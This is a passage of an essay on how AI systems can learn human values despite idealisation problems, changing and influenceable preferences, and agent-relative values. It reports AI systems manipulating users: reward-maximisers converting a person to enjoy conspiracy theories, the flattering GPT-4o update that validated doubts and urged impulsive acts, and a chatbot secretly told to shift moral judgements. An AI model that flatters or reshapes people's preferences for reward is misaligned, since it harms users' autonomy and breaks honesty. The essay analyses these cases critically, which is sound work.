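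Sobel replies that idealisation gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may love it when she tries it, so her present lack of interest is a poor guide to whether she would benefit. Similarly, a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would have her clear her palate between flavours and would vary their order. She has good reason to care about the result, because the test removes distortions without giving her anyone else's tastes. Rosati makes a related argument, that these theories identify people with their current motives and so ignore their ideals of who to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are part of a person's motives, so the adviser can take them into account. Including them keeps the adviser closer to Ana, but it also gives the adviser her conflicts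 about what sort of person to be.

These replies work best when the adviser differs from Ana in only a few respects. Yudkowsky sets a similar limit for human friends, who he thinks should extrapolate a person's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." But Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a machine powerful enough to grant any wish, because Fred could die if the machine explained the danger and then obeyed him. An AI system would therefore need to rely on an idealised Fred in the cases where that version differs most from the real Fred, who then has least reason to recognise himself in it.

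### Different routes to different advisers

Ana could become better informed in many ways. She might spend a year with new parents who treasure their sleep, then a year with musicians who think best at two in the morning. Or she might meet the musicians first, fall in love with one, and later see the parents as people who have given up. Both versions of Ana would have met the same people and could know the same facts, but they might give opposite advice, because much of what people care about comes from accidents such as whom they meet first or fall in love with.

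More information may not settle the conflict, even on a single route. Hume's argument that facts alone don't tell us what to want also applies to someone who knows all the facts. A fully informed Ana would know exactly how much fun the next hour would be and how impatient she would be at breakfast, but she would still have to decide how much each matters. She could give herself more time, or imagine a parliament in which delegates for her different concerns debate and vote, but the parliament's decision could depend on the voting rules.

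Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem. He says that different possible future versions of Fred, after years of education, would probably write different AI systems. He also grants that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different stable end points, although they might all lead to roughly the same one.

Nobody has shown that this convergence would happen. Defenders can hope for it, or they can do without it. One commenter on the outline of Sobel's argument points out that a good definition of baldness leaves it unsettled whether some people are bald, and that a theory of well-being can likewise leave it unsettled which of two lives is better. The advisers may also agree about a lot. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests that almost everyone's extrapolated self would object to being turned into paperclips,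 even if they disagreed about pizza toppings.

So a system could use idealised selves to rule out disasters, which would be valuable if the system is powerful enough to cause them. Ana's choice at eleven o'clock is more like the pizza toppings, because plausible versions of her disagree about it. Averaging their advice or picking one version's at random would be a further choice that somebody has to justify.

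### Choosing how to idealise someone

Nobody would accept just any procedure for changing what a person wants, since hitting Ana on the head or brainwashing her might do that. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, and David Enoch has argued that a theory that bases value on desire has no good way to do this. Sobel summarises Enoch's analogy with a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time, which a well-maintained watch will show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to maintain it. Likewise, if Ana's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the ones she has.

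Sobel answers that we can want an accurate view of the options without assuming that one of them is independently better. The ice-cream test, for example, is useful even though there is no correct favourite flavour. Sobel's answer is convincing for facts and experiences, but it doesn't settle whether to idealise Ana in a calm mood or a passionate one, or whether her plan for breakfast should outrank her pleasure in the evening.

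There seem to be three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to find a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since a person who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. Adding empathy, calm or consistency as well means deciding that these are good to have. Scientific standards, such as a preference for simple theories, are justified because they help scientists find the truth, so they don't carry over to this choice, where there is no independent truth to find.

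Another option is to use the procedure that Ana favours. This respects her, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as about when to go to bed. If she values consistency, for example, it is unclear why that value should be used to eliminate others. Her favoured procedure could also be a bad one. If she wanted to hear only from people who already agreed with her, her idealised self would never have encountered a serious objection.

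The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealised Ana would favour, but this is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what she would favour. Requiring that Ana endorse a procedure after going through it would let in far too many. If a cult thoroughly converted her, for example, she would be grateful for the conversion and recommend it to others. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of Ana spent a thousand years thinking about each step, we could still ask whether a hundred copies would have caught a mistake that the ten missed.

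One reply in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is that Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for getting reliable advice when human values are messy, not a theory of what makes things valuable, so it only has to work. The procedure then doesn't have to be perfect, but "reliable" still needs a standard. Yudkowsky agrees that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that programmers have to start with some satisfactory definition. He hopes the system can then find a better one. As a safeguard, he wants the system to ask a programmer or shut down when people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate. That would catch contradictions and wide disagreement, but not a procedure that reaches the wrong answer without producing either.

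### Advice that Ana can decline

These problems are worst if we expect an idealised self to settle what a person should do. Suppose Ana decides that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then somehow acquires it. By her own standard, she should now do whatever she would do. She can't find out what that is by consulting a better-informed Ana, because she already has full information. She has to make up her mind, and some of what she cares about afterwards will come from that decision.

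A more modest view keeps the original idea that people can be wrong about how to get what they want, as Fred is about the boxes and Ana was about the first care home. It also keeps the idea that they can choose to give weight to what various possible versions of themselves would say, much as they might ask several friends. An assistant could tell Ana that most of the versions of her it can model regret the late nights, and that the exceptions are mostly versions without young children. It would leave her to decide how much that matters.

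How much she should defer to a careful process of reflection depends on how settled her own views are. She has little to lose by following it if she has no idea what she wants from her evenings. But if she is certain that she wants to be patient with her children, she could lose something she cares about, because the process might change her mind.

This view suits an assistant that can ask and wait for an answer. A system that has to act on millions of questions without asking will need some procedure for settling people's inner conflicts, and its designers will have to defend that procedure as their own choice.

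## Preferences that change and are shaped by the system that learns them

Even an assistant that only offers Ana advice has to know what she wants, and she may give it one answer in March and another in June. There are four possible reasons. Her answers may be noisy, so that one time in ten she says half past eleven instead of eleven for no particular reason. She may have had no view until the assistant asked, and constructed one on the spot. She may have changed her mind, perhaps because her children now make their own breakfast, or the assistant may have changed what she wants.

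These cases call for different responses. An assistant can average out noise by asking often, but if Ana constructs her answers when asked, asking often only produces more constructed answers. If she has changed her mind, averaging her old and new answers may give a view she never held. If the assistant caused the change, her new answer partly reflects the assistant's influence.

### Noisy answers

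In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how steady people's moral judgements are over about two weeks. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on the patient, how much the patient used to drink, and how many years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 decisions in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

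Depending on the pair, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. These figures pool repeats from one sitting with repeats from different days, so they don't separate lapses of attention from changes of mind. To help separate them, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between two models of the same person fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people came to rely more on the fact they cared about most. They may have been tired and cutting corners, or have worked out what they thought. An AI system should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if people had worked out their view, but it can't tell which happened from choices alone.

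The AI models that Keswani and colleagues trained to predict people's choices were also less accurate for people with unstable preferences. They compared the 153 people who were unsteady both in their answers and in their fitted models with the 147 who were steady in both. The error rate in the unsteady group was 16 percentage points higher for a neural network trained on one person's answers, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone reverses her own answer to a question 15% of the time, no model can be right about more than 85% of her answers to it. But for the unsteady group, errors also tended to grow as the training data aged, which suggests that noise was not the only cause. The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and two weeks is too short to detect slower changes.

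### Answers constructed on the spot

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who published their first experiments on preference reversals in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50.

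The safe bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. They later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result in 1979 but reproduced it.

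Noise would produce reversals in both directions, but these ran mostly in one. No single utility function fits both answers, since the choice implies that the safe bet is better and the price implies that the long shot is better. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review this and related research, such as the finding that people favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. They conclude that asking about a preference influences how it forms. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended answers they had never given, also fit this conclusion.

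This doesn't mean that people construct all their preferences on the spot. Ana would want her children to be safe no matter how anyone asked. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing something changes how much people value it mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant could therefore ask about the same thing in two ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that Ana has no settled preference yet.

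### Changes over a lifetime

Other changes are slower and last longer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more weight to close relationships. These changes seem harmless, but people can also come to want less because their circumstances are bad.

The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't notice why he has stopped wanting them, which Elster contrasts with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived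 people in India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme told them more about health. Their discontent then rose sharply, so a system that maximised their satisfaction would have cancelled the programme.

Nussbaum responds by judging lives against a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and education, whatever they currently want. This protects people who have learned to expect too little. But someone who loses the use of her legs and takes up new ambitions has also adapted to what is possible, and it would be insulting to tell her that her contentment doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that an adaptive preference deserves respect if the person endorses it on reflection. That protects her, but the widows might also endorse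 their low expectations on reflection.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that both teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, and having one may change her values. She can't calculate whether parenthood is worth it, because she doesn't know how much she would value it, and her values now may differ from her values afterwards. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. One reply is that she can estimate how she would feel from what parents report. Those reports reduce her ignorance, but they don't address the possibility that she would be glad of her choice whether or not she had a child.

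### Which Ana should count

Suppose that if Ana gets used to early nights, she will keep the habit for ten years. The habit is worth +4 to her this year, while her children are small. In each of the next nine years she would rather spend her evenings with friends, so the habit is worth −2 by the preferences she has then. If only this year counts, the total is +4, and her assistant should help her form the habit. If all ten years count equally, the total is 4 − 18 = −14, and it should not.

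In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational for someone to do depends only on her state of mind at the time. On his view, Ana's relation to herself in five years matters no more to rationality than her relation to another person. She can care about her later self, as she cares about her friends, but rationality doesn't require her to adopt that self's preferences. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks that a person should combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If each later year gets the same weight, early nights are the better choice when that weight is below 2/9 of this year's.

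Past selves can have a claim too. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but fears that age will make him conservative. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. An assistant that Ana told to lock her phone "whatever I say later" would be in the wife's position if Ana then asked it to unlock the phone.

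The assistant affects which later self will exist, so agreeing on the weights would not be enough. For example, the assistant could fill Ana's feed with praise of early rising so that she comes to enjoy her early nights.

| What the assistant does | This year | Each later year | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her phone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps her form the habit | +4 | −2 | −14 |
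| Helps her form the habit and works on her tastes | +4 | +1 | +13 |

Her evenings are the same in the last two rows, and the 27-point difference comes entirely from replacing the nine later Anas who would have minded. A rule meant to be fair to her later selves gives the assistant a reason to produce selves who are easy to please. Instead, we could count the Anas who would have existed without the feed, but then her own growth under the assistant's influence would never count.

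### Adding changing rewards to the decision problem

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In an ordinary Markov decision process the reward function is fixed. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action *a* can change θ as well as the state of the world *s*:

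P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same person can score the same action differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Learning more about the person does not remove the ambiguity, since they assume that the system already knows all her reward functions and how these change.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original standards the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, and it keeps rising, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet,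 even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, and an assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment:

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob because he will enjoy the results |
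| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Any influence is fine if the last Bob approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system locks in early views, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | It can still push Derek into poetry |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | It serves clickbait |
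| Privileged reward | One "correct" version, such as an idealised self | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | It often can do nothing |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version he could become | It often can do nothing |

The first six definitions permit unwanted influence in at least some cases, and the last two avoid it by forbidding almost any action. Under the last definition, a policy is acceptable only if it rates at least as highly as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome. But if even one possible later Ana would have preferred no assistant,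 the system can't help her with her early nights.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. But a system that plans further ahead has more time to gain reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two reward functions and one irreversible change. If the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the original person ever could, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other without a theory of changing selves.

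### The flattering update

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard training of chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward definition, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have won them over. OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind after it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

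In a follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The new version did well in routine tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

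The episode is good evidence that training a model on people's immediate approval can make it flatter them. The update was available for only a few days, and OpenAI published no measurement of its users' preferences before and after it, so the episode doesn't show that the flattery changed what people wanted.

### Do assistants change what people want?

The best recent evidence on that question comes from the four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users that also measured loneliness. Depending on their group, participants talked every day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared participants' preferences before and after the trial for discussing personal issues with an AI system, a human, both or neither.

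| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The personal conversations probably caused the change, since people who talked about non-personal topics hardly changed. However, the groups already differed at the start, which is surprising after random assignment. The trial had enrolled 2,539 people, so those who disliked telling a machine about their lives may have dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but this can't fully correct for such dropouts. They also had no group without AI, and they measured what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

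The change in preference may partly reflect learning. Someone who tries pineapple and likes it has also changed her preference, without being manipulated. Shi and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI system or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI system would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. People rated the AI system's support higher than they had expected to.

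Flattery also seems to weaken people's preference for advice from friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. Those with the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A company that follows its users' choices would therefore have a reason to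 offer it.

How much people want an assistant can also diverge from how much they enjoy it, as with cravings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials with 3,534 people in which this happened over four weeks of exposure to AI models that sought a relationship with their users. The researchers found no clear benefit to users' psychological or social health.

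These experiments mostly concern people's attitudes to AI itself, and there is less evidence that assistants change broader values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas, and let most of them discuss the second one with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models not to recommend a decision or promote any values. On a values questionnaire, people who chatted rated personal interests such as achievement 0.31 to 0.43 scale points higher than people who read a fixed text. By the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. This looks more like an influence on how people constructed their answers than a lasting change in their values.

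The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for stricter judgement, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, though choosing the direction at random would have been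 a better test.

### Constructive Alignment

If assistants are going to influence what people want, designers could try to govern the influence directly. This is what Kanwal and Tran propose. Their model tracks a person's preferences at several levels, from passing urges to lasting values, along with her beliefs, the system's actions and the design of the interface. The system pursues its best estimate of her well-being within five constraints:

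- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she must not regret too much of what happened.
- Bounded influence: it may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
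- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

An assistant that followed these rules could not fill Ana's feed with false claims about sleep, and would have to give her time to get used to any change. Kanwal and Tran also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence. This seems sensible, since a recipe app has little need for a model of someone's identity.

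However, the proposal is an untested sketch, and some of the constraints would be easy to satisfy in the wrong way. For example, Ana's inner conflict would disappear if she stopped caring about breakfast with her children. Reflective endorsement, like the final-reward definition, depends on who she is at the end, so a system could pass by changing her until she approves. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limit is, how to measure changes in preference, or what baseline to use.

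Their formula for this limit also has a technical flaw, because it compares the average preferences a policy is expected to produce. Suppose we score Ana's attitude to early nights from −10 to 10, and without the assistant it would stay at 0. If a policy has an even chance of moving her to −8 or +8, her expected score is still 0, so the formula would count the policy as having no influence. A better formula would measure how far she moves in each case. Even then, the size of a change doesn't tell us whether it is good, since successful treatment for addiction may change someone more than a slow drift into cruelty does. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when addiction or discrimination has shaped people's preferences. They want designers to state such judgements openly, which would be useful but wouldn't remove the need to make them.

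### What makes influence legitimate

Teachers, friends and novels change what we want, and a parent who had no influence on a child would be a poor parent. This is a good reason to reject the aim of having no influence, but it doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable.

We can't tell good influence from bad using only the numbers in a decision problem. Suppose Bob is ten years old and the system gives him piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson (−100) and comes to love the rest (+100 each). The calculation is the same as before, but many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story behind an example can change our judgement of it even when the mathematics stays the same.

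One test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Teng and colleagues' chatbot probably fails this test, because its effect may have depended on hiding its instructions. It also matters whether the influence engages the person's judgement, as when a system shows Ana how she feels after a week of early nights, or bypasses it, as when the system repeats a slogan until she gives in. Ana should also be able to refuse, change her mind later, and hear from people who disagree.

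It also matters whether the adviser gains from the change. We would distrust a doctor who earned a commission on the treatment she recommended. A system that scores higher when people become easier to please has a similar conflict of interest, even if no one intended it. Developers can reduce this conflict by not training a system on approval that it helped create.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A child can't evaluate her education in advance, and a good teacher may not explain every method. Approval afterwards isn't enough either, since a cult's converts also approve. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) helps with some of these cases. It describes how a person can work towards values she doesn't yet fully have, for example by taking a class to learn to love classical music. If Ana is already trying to become a person who enjoys mornings, an assistant can help her do that without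 choosing the change for her.

The number of people a system advises matters too. A friend with a slight bias affects a few people, who have other friends, but a widely used assistant with the same bias could affect millions, each of whom would probably find the advice balanced. Rahman and colleagues found that models from three companies shifted people's stated priorities in nearly the same direction. Developers can only detect such shifts by comparing users with similar people who don't use the system, and repeating the comparison months later.

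Ana's assistant could tell her at the start that a year of early nights may change what she enjoys. She could agree to a three-month trial, stay able to switch off the lock, and set a date to reconsider the arrangement with her sister, who goes to bed at one in the morning. Her later selves can't consent in advance, but each can undo the arrangement as long as she controls the lock.

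## Whether values can be separated from the person who holds them

An assistant that learns from Ana has to store what it learns outside her, as a utility function, a set of written values or a reward model. That works only if her values can exist apart from her, as a recipe can exist apart from the cook who invented it. There are several reasons to doubt that they can, some much stronger than others.

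### Whether there is anything to copy

Researchers who want machines to learn human values disagree about what these values are. In *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Turchin and Denkenberger compare the theories of 22 authors up to early 2019. Some think values are hidden in the brain and behaviour is only evidence of them, while others think values exist only in behaviour, such as what people choose or approve. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay start from seven emotional systems that all mammals share, including rage, care and play. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that human values must be hard to define if so many different theories have good support.

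Alexey Turchin has also argued on his own account that "human values" doesn't name a thing in the mind at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Value learning needs a finite and stable set of facts about a person that explains her choices and is much simpler than her whole brain. (If it weren't simpler, copying the brain would work better.)
2. No part of the brain stores such a set, just as no single neuron in an artificial network stores the network's habits. What a person does also depends heavily on her situation.
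3. So "her values" is a description that observers find useful, and more than one description may fit.

He compares this to a mountain with several summits, which we can call one mountain or several depending on how closely we look. A utility function that a programmer has written into a machine is different, because it exists whether or not anyone describes it.

Turchin supports the second premise with social psychology. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk and had them pass a man who seemed to need help. About 63% of the students with time to spare helped him, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Turchin also cites an estimate that personality and past behaviour predict what someone will do in a new situation with a correlation of at most about 0.3.

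This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who hurried past may have valued kindness and also not wanted to keep an audience waiting. The estimate is about single occasions, and people's average behaviour over many occasions is easier to predict. A description also doesn't need a matching part in the brain to be accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. No part of a chair is its centre of gravity, but we can work out where it is and use it to predict when the chair will tip over.

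People also often learn each other's values and act on them successfully. Ana's sister has never seen a complete list of what Ana cares about, but she knows not to discuss their father's illness in front of the children. One of Turchin's readers asked whether alignment needs his first premise, since a system could know that almost nobody wants to be injured or to lose someone they love. Turchin answered that it would be hard to write a complete and safe list of such preferences. But in the same discussion he said he might only need a machine that obeys human norms and brings him tea without killing his cat.

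His argument therefore counts against the idea that Ana has one complete set of values in her head, but not against partial descriptions of her values that are good enough to act on. But these descriptions come from ordinary life, where other things keep each value in check. Turchin points out that a taste for good food works well in a body that eventually feels full. A system that knew about the taste and had unlimited food would also need to know about fullness, and for many values nobody knows what the corresponding limit is.

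### My child, my promise

Ana thinks, "I want my children to be safe." If a machine adopted this wish word for word, "my children" would refer to the machine's children, and it has none. Philosophers call such values agent-relative, because they refer to whoever holds them.

A value's reference to the person who holds it is hard to remove. The philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but a belief that he could express only with the word "I" made him stop and look in his own trolley.

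We can write an agent-relative value as V(w, x), which is how good the world *w* is from the position of person *x*. A machine could then acquire Ana's wish in three ways:

| What the machine maximises | What it cares about |
|---|---|
| V(w, machine) | Its own children, if it ever has any |
| V with the reference to a person removed | Children in general, Ana's no more than anyone else's |
| V(w, Ana) | Ana's children |

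The fear that a machine with human values would care about the wrong things applies to the first row. Russell answers that a machine should serve a person's preferences without having them, which is the third row. This is also how the robot in the assistance game avoids wanting coffee for itself.

Turchin suspects that a machine would find other people's welfare a burden and look for ways to escape it. That would follow if the machine already had aims of its own that conflicted with that welfare. Russell's design gives the machine no aims of its own, although developers may not be able to train a system that has only the aim they intended.

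Russell's distinction handles the case of Ana's children, but promises are harder. Suppose Ana has promised to visit her aunt on Sunday, and V counts the promises she keeps. A machine that maximises V(w, Ana) could then raise the score by talking her into making many easy promises. But Ana thinks she owes this visit to this aunt; she isn't trying to keep as many promises as possible. A designer could instead treat the promise as a limit on what the machine may do or encourage, which makes it more like a norm than a preference. Because values refer to their holder, a machine shouldn't naively copy them, and doesn't need to. The same fact shows that a score for outcomes is sometimes the wrong way to represent what the machine has learned.

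### Which Ana to learn from

Putting Ana's name in the formula assumes we know who counts as Ana. In Shah's thought experiment about ambitious value learning, the system watches her in simulations where she has false memories. In an online discussion of this idea, one reader objected that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values. If so, the system would be collecting the values of many people, most of whom are not Ana.

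Shah suggested that the system could keep all her real memories and simulate only what happens from now on. But he added that if different experiences make different people with different values, there would be no true utility function for the system to find. That would defeat ambitious value learning and every other approach in which an AI system optimises expected utility.

The reader thought things might not be that bad, and proposed two stages. The system would first learn how Ana wants to live while she works out her values, perhaps somewhere safe with time to think and talk to other people. It would then learn her full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. They might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the system argue with them about what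 they care about. The reader admitted that they were almost certainly mistaken about such things.

Another participant found it obvious that he would be a different person if his life had gone differently. He hoped that, starting from who he is now, his views would end up close to what he currently finds most important. Shah pointed out that even from that starting point, a person's values are not settled, because their goals in life may depend on which convincing moral arguments they hear.

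Shah's remark about expected utility shows how much we would have to give up if the objection were right, but it doesn't refute the objection. An objection can rule out a whole family of methods and still be correct, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already think that designers should stop treating alignment as maximising someone's utility. The objection's claim about identity is weaker. A new job or a new friend changes what Ana wants without turning her into somebody else, and even after what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, she would still owe her old debts. Her history does undermine the hope of finding one function that covers every life she might have led, but an assistant that learns what she wants now and checks again later doesn't need such a function.

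### Making something matter

An employer in another city offers Ana a much more interesting job, but her father's care home is near where she lives now. She finds out all she can about both options and is still torn. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks more information may not help her, because there may be nothing further to find out.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls a choice hard when the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She says such options are "on a par", and regards parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Typically, each option is better in some respects and the two are similar in overall value. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and a philosopher, and distinguishes such choices from ones that are merely painful to make.

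The usual evidence that two options can be unequal without either being better is the small-improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* explains. Suppose the new employer adds €500 a year to its offer and Ana is still torn. The options can't have been equal before, because then the extra money would have made the job better. The test is not conclusive, because one option could be better without her knowing which, and €500 wouldn't remove that doubt. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* acknowledges that some philosophers explain hard choices this way, but rejects the explanation. Its main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. He would probably have been torn even if he had known exactly what each choice would achieve.

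Chang is most interested in how people respond to hard choices. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang said in a 2025 lecture that people either commit or drift. A woman can drift into a relationship with Harry, choosing to be with him while he remains on a par with Tom or Dick. If she commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Ruth Chang, DPhil* describes this part of rational agency as "making things matter".

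If Chang is right, Ana's assistant can't learn in advance whether she has more reason to take the job or to stay, because neither is true until she commits. Watching her afterwards won't show what she valued beforehand, because her commitment created the reason an observer would find.

An assistant that knew Ana very well might still predict that she would commit to staying, and turn the job down for her. Chang grants that machines can make such predictions, but she thinks the machine's values will diverge from the person's if the person never makes the commitment. Even if the assistant were right about what Ana would have decided, she would be living near her father without having chosen to. On Chang's account, staying would then be no better for her than leaving.

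Chang therefore proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. She doesn't want to ban machines from making decisions, which she considers unrealistic. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open, but never because the options are on a par. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project to build her ideas into AI design, funded by a British grant for AI safety. *artificial intelligence and value alignment*, an ANU lecture notice, mentions progress on versions that use symbolic programs and language models.

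To hand a choice back, a machine has to notice that it is hard, and a system that adds up weighted scores will always find a winner or a tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* suggests giving the system several sets of weights, each of which a person could reasonably accept, and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. Suppose we score Ana's options out of ten for work and for family, and it would be reasonable for her to give work anything from 40% to 60% of the weight:

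| Option | Work | Family | Total with work at 40% | Total with work at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| New job | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| New job with slightly better terms | 9.5 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
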